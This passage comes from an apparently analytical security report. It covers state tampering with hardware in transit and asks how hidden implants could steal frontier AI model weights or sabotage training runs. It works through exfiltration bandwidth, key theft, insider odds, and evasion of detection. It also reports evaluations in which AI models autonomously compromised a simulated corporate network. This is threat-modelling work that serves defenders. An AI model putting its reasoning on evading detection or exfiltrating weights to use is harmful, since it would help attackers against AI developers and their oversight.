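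About 25 people, working six days a week, searched the eleven tons of material that came back. On the evening of July 23, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, and X-rays of the whole machine then showed the implant. His colleagues still argued the next morning about whether it was a bug, since some models had memory that could explain the extra circuits. The technician attributed the discovery to luck. Many of his colleagues had expected to find a bug in the cipher machines, but the Soviets had targeted the typewriter, which handled text before it was encrypted.

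Nobody could say afterward how much the Soviets had learned. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI couldn't find out where the altered typewriters had been or who had used them.

### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The Soviets tampered with equipment as it crossed their own border, while NSA had a way to tamper with equipment going to other countries. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked agency documents that describe the method. The clearest is NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal newsletter ("SIGINT" is signals intelligence). NSA intercepted shipments of servers, routers and similar devices, diverted them to a secret location, opened the packages carefully and installed what the article calls "beacon implants". It then repackaged the devices and sent them on to the customer.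 Once a device was running, its beacon could contact NSA's covert infrastructure and give the agency access.

The article's example is equipment for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company. NSA knew that the devices would go into the company's internet backbone. After several months one of the beacons called back, and NSA discovered that the mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. It could then collect records of who called whom and where they were. The author, a manager in the unit responsible, describes interceptions of this type as some of the unit's most productive operations. The author was promoting the unit's work to colleagues and may have exaggerated, but is unlikely to have said this about a technique that rarely worked.

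The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which draws on further documents from the Snowden archive, describes a second operation. According to a 2013 slide, NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer at an "overseas location" and put beacons in the equipment, which was for a network that carried classified phone calls over the internet. NSA also learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, which made later attempts easier.

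American allies appear in the same documents. An internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies recorded that France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax equipment to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could read everything those systems processed. It also recorded that Germany's service had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components. These two entries are less reliable than NSA's descriptions of its own work because they repeat what a source or a partner agency told the Americans.

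It is unclear from the newsletter whether the beacons were added parts or altered firmware, and NSA used both kinds of implant. The difference matters because secure boot and attestation would now block or reveal much of the firmware an attacker could install during a delivery. The documents are therefore good evidence that a state can intercept a particular customer's shipment and return it without arousing suspicion, but much weaker evidence that it could get past a modern check.

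### Hezbollah's pagers and radios

Israel went further and became the supplier of the devices it tampered with. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded a day later. According to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, the two attacks killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000.

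Two former agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told CBS News that Mossad built explosives into the radios' batteries at its own facility and sold Hezbollah more than 16,000 of the radios through shell companies, at a price high enough to avoid suspicion. They said the radios then lay dormant for ten years.

Mossad turned to pagers later. It learned that Hezbollah bought them from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, so it used shell companies to license the brand and manufactured a larger model itself. It advertised the model online with fake testimonials and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah already knew, who did not know whom she was working for. It quoted other would-be buyers a price meant to put them off. Ynet's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation* quotes David Barnea, then Mossad's director, as saying that the pager operation began in late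 2022 and that the first delivery, of only 500 pagers, came in the weeks before October 7, 2023. About 5,000 were in use a year later.

Hezbollah checked a delivery of pagers for explosives in February 2024 and reported nothing suspicious, according to Deccan Herald's *How Israel’s bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* (2024), which carries reporting by Reuters. The agents had designed a detonator that did not show up on X-rays.

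By August someone in Hezbollah had become suspicious anyway. At a conference in April 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu disclosed part of what followed. Israel's military censor held back an account by Yoav Gallant, the defense minister at the time, until September 2026, when Ynet published it in *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026). Gallant said Israel killed the man who suspected the pagers, then destroyed test equipment arriving in Lebanon, and struck other targets to disguise the reason. The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed* identifies the equipment as a special X-ray machine sent by Iran. Hezbollah then sent three pagers to Iran for examination, and Israel set off the rest before anyone could report a result. Gallant regretted the timing because most of the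 radios were still in warehouses.

Almost all of this information comes from the attackers, who gain from appearing unstoppable. One of the former agents told CBS News that Mossad wants its enemies to feel vulnerable and to keep guessing. But the explosions confirm that a state sold its enemy thousands of altered devices and that the buyer's checks did not find them in time.

The pager attack is only partly comparable to tampering with AI hardware. The pagers were bombs with no spying function, so they never had to send out data or produce subtly wrong results, either of which might have exposed them. A fake supplier of leading accelerators is also implausible, because so few companies make them. A fake supplier of power supplies, cables or network parts is more plausible, because AI companies buy these from many vendors.

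### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that operatives of China's People's Liberation Army had put tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China. The chips allegedly gave them access to servers at about 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources in companies and government.

The companies' denials of Bloomberg's story were unusually direct. Supermicro published a statement by Steve Schmidt, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said within days that they had no reason to doubt the companies.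 DHS later told a Senate committee in writing that it had no evidence for the claims. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, told The Intercept that he doubted the story.

Supermicro also hired an outside firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co., to examine its motherboards, including the types mentioned in the article. According to Fortune (2018), the firm found no malicious hardware, but Supermicro did not release the firm's name or report. This helps Supermicro's case only a little, because an audit of a sample could easily have missed tampering limited to a few batches for particular customers.

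In February 2021, Bloomberg's reporters returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which drew on interviews with more than 50 people. The article made three allegations, which differ in how well they are supported and in what they would mean for attestation.

The best-supported case is also the simplest, an attack through software that involved no hardware tampering. According to Robertson and Riley, Chinese hackers got into Intel's network in 2014 through an update downloaded from Supermicro's website. Intel confirmed that it had dealt with a problem in another company's software on two systems that year, and said it had lost no data.

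In the second case, according to six former officials, the Pentagon found in 2010 that thousands of Supermicro servers were sending information about its unclassified networks to China. The code responsible was in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Machines from different factories had the same code, which suggested to investigators that someone had inserted it during design. The NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the incident occurred. If it did, it is a warning that attestation can miss even hostile firmware. If a manufacturer unknowingly builds hostile code into its official firmware, an infected machine's measurements will match the expected ones.

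The third allegation is also about added chips, but it has named sources. Mukul Kumar, former security chief of the chip designer Altera, recalled an FBI briefing in 2015 about a chip that "was not supposed to be there". Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, said that Air Force officials had told him of a chip blended into a board's wiring. Mike Janke said that two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the FBI and shared some details with him. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, said that a colleague had told him about the chips.

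These people spoke on the record, which makes them more credible than the anonymous sources of 2018. But all four were repeating what others had told them, and none claimed to have examined a board. The scale is also unclear. Kumar remembered agents speaking of thousands of affected servers, while two former officials told Robertson and Riley that investigators had found small batches over time. Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has confirmed finding a malicious chip.

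Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and pointed out that several of the agencies said to have investigated the company were still buying its products. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, asked why no chip had turned up in public in more than two years. He also cited the security researcher Matt Tait's view that third- and fourth-hand sources were not enough to support such a big claim against such blunt denials.

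The 2021 article also includes evidence unrelated to Supermicro. In a 2010 criminal trial, a man who had managed a Marine Corps network center in Iraq testified that the military had bought Lenovo laptops with an added chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials confirmed his description to Bloomberg. Lenovo said the US military had never raised such a concern with it. Court testimony carries more weight than a briefing remembered years later, but here too nobody has publicly shown the chip or published an analysis of it.

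The claim about added chips therefore remains unproven, and the version with thousands of servers is hard to believe. Servers change hands, break down and end up with recyclers, and after 2018 any researcher who found such a chip would have become famous. A few altered boards sent to selected customers would be much harder to rule out. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver told The Intercept that the 2018 story could safely be dismissed, but that the attack it described would have worked.

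### What the confirmed cases have in common

| Operation | Where the attacker had custody | Known scale | How long it went on | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad | At customs | 16 machines | About eight years | A warning from an ally, then a search |
| Syrian telephone company | In transit | One company's order | At least several months | A leak from the attacker |
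| Hezbollah's radios | Manufacture and sale | More than 16,000 | About ten years | The attacker set them off |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Manufacture and sale | About 5,000 | About a year | The attacker set them off |

In every case the attacker knew who would receive the equipment before altering it. This made the work worthwhile and kept altered units away from strangers who might open one up. Mossad also set a high price to deter outside buyers.

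Each attacker also had the equipment to itself for a while, without having to break into the place where the target would use it. The Soviets needed only their own customs service and half an hour per typewriter. This is the main argument for protecting AI hardware on its way from the factory.

How many units an attacker alters depends on how it controls the equipment. An attacker that holds someone else's goods temporarily alters only a few, because each additional unit takes time and adds to the risk of discovery. Mossad could alter thousands because it controlled the supplier and sold to a single customer. An attacker tampering at an independent factory that serves many customers, as Bloomberg alleged, would have neither advantage. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that such an attack is plausible but very risky for the attacker,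 who usually has safer options.

AI companies fit the first of these conditions well. They place large orders for distinctive servers, which travel to data centers whose locations are often public. Whether a state also gets custody of the equipment depends on where it is made, assembled and stored, and which borders it crosses.

### Rare, or rarely found?

A few confirmed operations in half a century could mean that states hardly ever tamper with equipment. It could also mean that victims hardly ever notice, or don't tell anyone when they do. If states carry out N operations, victims detect a fraction d of them, and a fraction p of the detected cases becomes public, then the expected number of public cases is

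N × d × p.

Two operations, with d and p both at 70%, would give about one public case. Fifty operations, with d at 10% and p at 20%, would also give one. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting known cases can't settle the question without separate evidence about N, d and p.

The evidence suggests that many cases have been missed. The Moscow embassy needed about 250 replacement typewriters in 1984, so the 13 altered ones were roughly 5% of them. The Americans had not identified any of the 13 before that July, even though technicians had looked. In a secret 2009 estimate that The Intercept later published, US intelligence agencies admitted that they knew little about supply-chain attacks, largely because they had no reliable way to detect them. Inspection methods have improved since then, but computers are also much more complicated than typewriters.

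Tampering is also not reliably made public. According to the 2009 estimate, victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents. GUNMAN became public only because someone told CBS in 1985, and the director of the CIA was furious about the leak. Robertson and Riley similarly attribute the silence about Supermicro to a government decision to keep its findings secret. That may be right, but secrecy could explain a lack of evidence for almost any claim, so it isn't evidence for this one.

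There are good reasons to think N is small as well. The 2009 estimate described these operations as difficult and expensive. FitzPatrick observed that most organizations have plenty of weaknesses an attacker can exploit without touching the supply chain, and a state that can get in with a phishing email has no reason to intercept a shipment. Trammell Hudson, another hardware researcher, found it "very puzzling" that so few firmware attacks had come to light, and suggested that either the industry is bad at detecting them or attackers save them for a few carefully chosen targets.

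The Snowden documents are the best evidence on this point, because they come from an attacker and don't depend on a victim noticing anything. They describe only a handful of specific operations, but they also describe a standing organization with its own staff, workshop and procedures, which no agency would maintain for something it did once a decade. A 2007 presentation says NSA used supply-chain operations for "isolated or complex networks", which ordinary hacking could not reach. The documents cover one agency and end in 2013, so they may not describe what China or Russia does now. Still, they favor Hudson's second explanation, though they don't exclude the first.

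State tampering is probably rare across all the equipment in the world, so an ordinary company can reasonably worry about other things first. But it may be fairly common among the few targets that matter greatly to a state and that the state can't reach over the internet. The public record would look much the same either way. An AI company that isolates its cluster to protect valuable weights joins that smaller group, so it should not be much reassured by how few cases are known.

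## How useful hidden hardware is for stealing model weights

Getting an implant into an AI company's equipment is only the start of a theft. The implant has to be in a machine that handles the weights, it has to pick up something useful there, the attacker has to get that information out, and nobody must notice before the job is finished. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked:

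P(theft) = P(reach) × P(see) × P(get out) × P(stay hidden)

If each step had a 50% chance of success, the attacker would succeed about 6% of the time. One step with a very low chance of success can ruin an operation that otherwise goes well, and for an implant that step is usually getting the data out.

### Reaching the weights and seeing them

An implant's greatest advantage is that the victim installs it, inside a server that arrives with the company's own paperwork. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a Weight Enclave has no outside connection and runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so an outside hacker has to find another way in. RAND cites the security firm ESET's count of 17 malware frameworks, all probably the work of states, that used USB devices to get into isolated networks over 15 years. One expert also told RAND that isolated classified networks had about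 300 unintended communications a year. But a hacker has to wait for such an accident, or for an employee to carry an infected drive inside.

The attacker also needs an implant in a server that holds the weights. This is easier when a company serves a model to many users, because it copies the weights to many machines. But a large model doesn't fit in one machine. Eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 640 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Newer accelerators have more memory, but models have also grown. An implant in a single server may therefore have access to only part of the weights, and RAND treats it as an open question whether part of a model would be useful to a thief.

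The data an implant captures depends on where it is installed. Inside the accelerator package the weights are in plaintext, but hardly anyone can add a part there except during manufacture. An implant on the circuit board captures whatever crosses the connections between chips. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to encrypt those connections, and want data to enter and leave the accelerator encrypted so that the host computer never handles plaintext. On such a machine, an interposer would collect terabytes of ciphertext that the attacker couldn't read.

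An implant might still learn something from side channels. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study, gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method that raises a number to a secret power by repeatedly multiplying and squaring. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who can follow the power use closely can work out the secret number. RAND also describes researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment, and warns that accelerators may be more vulnerable than older types of chip because their designs are newer. However, these attacks reveal keys of only a few hundred bits, while a model has trillions.

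### How long it takes to send a model

The time to send something is its size divided by the rate:

T = S / R

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years, at 1 kilobit per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about four minutes at only 1 bit per second.

A trillion parameters is a reasonable round number, but it may be low. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a leading Chinese model with openly available weights, lists 2.8 trillion. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. These weights are public and don't need to be stolen, but their size can be used to test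 the arithmetic.

| What the attacker sends | Size in bits | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 4 minutes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| 100 kilobytes of code or notes | 8 × 10⁵ | 9 days | 13 minutes | Under a second | Under a second |
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 254,000 years | 254 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
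| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits each | 1.12 × 10¹³ | 355,000 years | 355 years | 130 days | 3.1 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits each | 4.48 × 10¹³ | 1.4 million years | 1,420 years | 519 days | 12 hours |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time by three quarters, with some loss of accuracy that a thief might accept. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, but this helps a thief less, because different inputs use different parameters and a thief who wants the whole model needs nearly all of them.

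By the same formula, an implant would have to transmit continuously at about 355 kilobits per second to send the 4-bit version within a year. The Soviet typewriter bugs avoided discovery by transmitting in short bursts. An implant that transmitted only 1% of the time would need more than 35 megabits per second while active. An ordinary radio can reach that rate, but the signal would be much easier to notice.

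Using more implants would speed up the theft, but the added risk of discovery would offset some of the benefit. A hundred devices that each sent a different part of a trillion-parameter model at 1 kilobit per second would finish in about two and a half years. But if each device independently had a 2% chance of being discovered, the company would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, and would then presumably search for the others.

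Slowness also gives the defender more time to notice the implant, whereas a key would be gone within minutes. Suppose the company has a 5% chance each month of noticing an implant. One that needs three months has an 86% chance of finishing, and one that needs 17 months, roughly what the 16-bit version takes at 1 megabit per second, has a 42% chance.

RAND similarly reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through side channels, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow, but that an attacker could use side channels to steal a key. Side channels were among the attacks on which RAND's experts differed most. The argument about speed is weaker for implants, because an implant can contain a good radio built to leak data.

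An attacker could get the weights out faster in two ways. If the cluster has a connection to the internet, an implant could use the company's own network, and at 1 gigabit per second it could send the whole model within a day. That traffic would pass through equipment that the company controls and can monitor, and an isolated network with a cap on outgoing data closes this route. Alternatively, a part with hidden storage could keep a copy until someone took it out of the building, for example as a faulty component on its way to repair. A small solid-state drive can hold 1.4 terabytes, so the attacker would have to get hold of the part but would not be limited by transmission speed. RAND counts discarded storage devices among the easy, low-risk opportunities for a thief.

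Unless one of these faster ways is available, an implant is much better suited to stealing a key or giving an attacker remote access than to copying the weights. Remote access needs very little capacity. A link of 1 kilobit per second carries about 125 characters of text a second, which is far more than anyone can type and enough for sending commands to a machine.

A slow link is also enough to steal the ideas behind a model, which can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. But the experts they consulted rated using human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, so a state may not need hidden hardware if it can get the ideas from a researcher.

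### What a stolen key is worth

If the company encrypts its stored weights, an attacker who steals the key still has to copy terabytes of data, because the encrypted file is about as large as the weights themselves. But with the key, the attacker can use any encrypted copy, including one outside the cluster.

Such copies exist more often than companies intend. RAND lists backups, checkpoints saved during training and copies that a researcher meant to delete, and says security teams may not know about all of them. At Uber, attackers exploited database backups in an environment with weaker protection than the main system. Even the SL5 standard requires companies to move data on encrypted physical media if they want to send more out of a Weight Enclave than the cap allows, because enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection. A disk like this could contain the complete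 weights. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for physical safeguards, but these are the only obstacle left for an attacker who already has the key. An attacker can also copy the encrypted disk first and wait for the key.

A key that gives access to a system, rather than decrypting a file, is useful only if the attacker can reach the system. In an attack that RAND calls Storm-0558, hackers obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service. They got into the accounts of dozens of organizations because anyone can connect to Outlook over the internet. The same kind of key for an isolated cluster would be useless until the attacker had some connection to the cluster. Likewise, a stolen signing key could make hostile code look like code the company had approved for a Weight Enclave, but someone would still have to get the code inside. A key like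 those extracted in TEE.fail lets an attacker forge attestation reports, but that helps only if the attacker also controls a machine that the company would then trust with its weights.

If a company changes its keys every month, a stolen key can't decrypt data encrypted after the next change, but it can still decrypt old copies encrypted with it.

Keys may be hard to get, even though they take little time to send. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host system cannot access. An implant next to the chip would then have to obtain the key through a side channel, or the attacker would have to defeat the chip's physical protection. By RAND's scores, an OC5 attacker has roughly even odds of defeating that protection, and all other attackers have lower odds. The attacker needs both the key and an encrypted copy of the weights, so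 the probabilities multiply here as well. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with a 30% chance of getting the key and an independent 30% chance of getting the copy has a 9% chance of getting both. The company can prevent the theft by stopping either step.

### Insiders, software flaws and stolen passwords

A state chooses an implant only if it looks better than the alternatives, which are good. The prices in the comparison below come from RAND, and the other entries are rough judgments.

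| Route | Cost | Delay | Deniability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Possibly a cheap device, but expensive to place | Until the altered equipment arrives and goes into use, often months | Many people have handled the equipment, but the device remains as evidence | Isolated machines, but only the altered ones |
| Insider | A bribe, or years of preparation for a planted employee | Months or years | Poor if the person confesses or reports the approach | Whatever the person may access, including isolated systems |
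| Unknown software flaw | $10,000 to $2.5 million for one flaw | Hours to months | Good, because attackers can delete traces and use common tools | Many machines at once, if the attacker can connect to them |
| Stolen password or login | From $400 a month for a phishing service | Hours to weeks | Good, because the activity looks like an employee's | Whatever the account may access, but seldom an isolated network |

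Insiders are the strongest competition for an implant, because they too can get at isolated machines. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example with 50 employees who can read the full weights. If the company could be 98% sure of each one, and they acted independently, the chance that none of them would steal the weights is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of them, considering that the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that a state can bribe people, threaten their families or appeal to their beliefs.

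The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation somewhat overstates the risk because a state still has to find the one person who would agree without alerting the other 49. But it does show that a company can reduce the risk by limiting how many people have access. With only five such people, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. If no single person can read all the weights, one disloyal employee isn't enough to leak them. Nevo recommends this, and the SL5 standard moves toward it by requiring two people to authorize critical operations.

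It is hard to say how often states use insiders. Nevo mentions Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 out of conviction, but points out that there is much less open research on human intelligence operations than on hacking. Insiders are also risky for the attacker because they can change their minds or be interrogated. A hardware implant avoids both risks, but it can't adapt to unexpected situations as a person can.

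The two routes can also support each other. RAND repeats a Yahoo News report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. An implant that someone must place or retrieve has the weaknesses of an insider operation as well as its own.

Remote attacks usually exploit software flaws. Attackers particularly value zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. RAND cites an earlier study in which outsiders took a median of five years to discover the same flaw, so an attacker who buys a zero-day can use it in many operations. States can also get zero-days without buying them. Nevo described Chinese regulations that require researchers and organizations with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government. Nevo considers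 AI companies attractive targets because the software and firmware for machine learning is less secure than most, partly as a result of the industry's haste.

A state would also find it hard to reach as many targets with hardware implants as with software. In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, hackers put a backdoor in updates to a widely used network management product. About 18,000 organizations installed the compromised updates. The hackers then singled out more than 200 of them for closer attention and had about 14 months before anyone noticed. To do the same with implants, a state would have to place thousands of devices in advance, nearly all of them in equipment it had no interest in.

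Stealing passwords is even cheaper. RAND describes a phishing service that can defeat some types of two-step login for $400 a month. It also describes Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung largely by deceiving employees. An AI company that can't yet stop such attacks has little reason to X-ray its servers for hidden hardware.

### AI models that break into networks

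Software attacks are also becoming easier because AI models can carry them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had not planted a way in, and the security controls were stronger than those of an earlier simulated network that a model first defeated in April. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

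Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two successful models, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. RAND's budget for an amateur attacker, up to $1,000, would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

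The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards might not matter to a state, since it could train its own model or remove them from an open-weight one. The missing security team matters more, because a frontier AI company would have one. The target was also a simulated corporate network, not a cluster whose machines have no path to the outside.

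Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so well-defended systems still present a serious obstacle.

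AI-assisted attacks have also begun to appear outside the laboratory. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and at lower cost.

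### Whether this makes implants more or less likely

A state has even less reason to use an implant where ordinary hacking works. It loses little if a hacking attempt fails and can try again the next day, whereas a failed implant may expose a whole supply route.

But defenders can use the same models. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI allows people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large vendors now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand in one month. A company that keeps up with these fixes and takes its cluster off the internet removes many of the openings that a software attack needs, but neither step affects an implant in the power supply.

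Which effect is stronger depends on the target. Let V be the value of the weights to the state, let p_h and p_s be the chances of success with hardware and with software, and let c_h and c_s be their costs. Hardware is the better choice when

V × (p_h − p_s) > c_h − c_s.

Suppose the weights are worth $500 million to the state and a hardware operation costs $10 million more than a software attack. The extra spending is worthwhile if hardware is more than two percentage points more likely to succeed. Against a company with ordinary security, software might work 80% of the time and hardware 10%, so the state would choose software. If isolation and good patching cut the software figure to 5%, the implant becomes the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but the extra cost of hardware is a weak deterrent when the weights are worth so much more.

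For most AI companies today, attacks that exploit weak passwords and software flaws are probably a larger danger than hidden hardware. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Until a company fixes its passwords and software, an implant is not a state's best option. The few companies that build something like a Weight Enclave have more reason to worry about hardware.

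A state could also combine the two, using an implant with a slow radio link to gain a first foothold inside an isolated network and an AI model to do the hacking from there. The models in the UK test show how much an attacker might then achieve without a skilled operator. The attacker would still have to get the weights out, so the limit on transfer speed would remain, but even a very simple implant is more useful than it would have been a few years ago.

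A state can buy a zero-day when it needs one, but it has to alter a server before the customer receives it. A state that expects an AI company to isolate its clusters later therefore has reason to place implants before then, even if stolen passwords and phishing are enough to steal the weights for now.

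## How useful hidden hardware is for sabotaging training, and what exposes it

A saboteur doesn't have to get any data out. An implant meant to spoil a training run could act on a timer, or whenever its machine is busy, without ever sending a signal, so isolating the cluster would not stop it. The step that most limits theft drops out of the calculation:

P(sabotage) = P(reach) × P(do harm) × P(stay hidden)

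Isolation still makes sabotage harder to direct. An attacker with no link to the implant can't choose when it acts, correct a mistake or see the effect. A state might spend years placing hardware in a rival's cluster and never learn whether it made the rival's model worse.

The SL5 standard bases its building rules on ICD 705, the US government's requirements for rooms that hold classified information. Thiergart and colleagues write that how much of ICD 705 a company needs depends on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or sabotage as well.

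### Outages, delays and wrong results

In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model, measure how far off its predictions were (the loss), and calculate how to change each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient). In a large cluster, many groups of machines each hold a copy of the model, work on different data, and average their gradients before updating the weights. Every group therefore waits for the slowest one, and an error in one group can reach all the copies.

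Causing an outage is the easiest kind of sabotage, because an implant only has to make its machine fail, but it is also the most conspicuous. Companies regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so a crash loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Thousands of machines failing together, as Hezbollah's pagers did in 2024, could stop a cluster for weeks, but the attacker could do this only once.

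An implant might instead slow a machine down. If one server takes 25% longer over each step and all the others wait for it, a 90-day run takes about 112 days. But machines are easy to time, so a delay long enough to matter is hard to hide unless it affects so many machines that slowness looks normal. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses to find defective accelerators, and mentions that the system has also helped find slow machines.

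Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. It is potentially the most harmful kind of fault, because the company keeps training from the wrong result, but it is also the hardest to cause on purpose. An implant outside the accelerator package can alter data only on connections that aren't protected against tampering. It might also disturb the chip's power, but the attacker would have little control over the resulting errors. To change the arithmetic in a controlled way, the attacker would have to alter the inside of the chip, which in practice requires access to its design or manufacture.

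### What a rival state would gain

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

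There are good objections to the analogy. A state can't easily tell how close a rival is to a decisive advantage, so it is unclear when the state would act. It also can't be as confident that sabotage would work as it can be with a nuclear weapon. Hidden hardware fits the theory particularly badly, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a rival that learned of an implant would remove it. But a state could want to delay a rival even if sabotage has no value as a deterrent. If a lab is close to automating its own research, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal to its competitors.

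A foreign state might also plant backdoors for use in a war that may never come. According to an essay published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), such backdoors don't hurt a company's profits in peacetime. The company therefore has less reason to prevent them than the country as a whole does.

| What the state wants | Sabotage that would serve it | Main difficulty for the attacker |
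|---|---|---|
| To delay a rival by weeks or months | Repeated outages or slower machines | Operators measure both |
| To stop a rival at a chosen moment | Many outages at once | Needs many implants and a common trigger, and looks deliberate |
| To make a rival's model worse | Silently wrong results | The effect is hard to predict and hard to observe |
| To control how a rival's model behaves | A backdoor in the model | Hidden hardware handles numbers without knowing what they mean |

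The last aim, teaching a model a particular hidden behavior, is the least plausible for hardware. An attacker would have to coordinate changes to the model's weights over many steps, and poisoning the training data is much simpler. Delay is the most plausible aim, because an implant can cause it by crude means and a company can easily mistake the cause for bad luck.

### How often clusters fail by themselves

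Large training runs fail so often that a few extra failures would attract little attention. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. By the figures that Zheng and colleagues cite, something interrupted the run about every 2.78 hours, or roughly 466 times in 54 days. An implant that caused one more interruption each day would have raised the daily average from 8.6 to 9.6. But if each restart took half an hour, the run would have lost only about 2% more of its time, so outages that stay within the normal range do little harm.

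Silent corruption is much rarer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in those 54 days to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures exclude any errors that nobody noticed.

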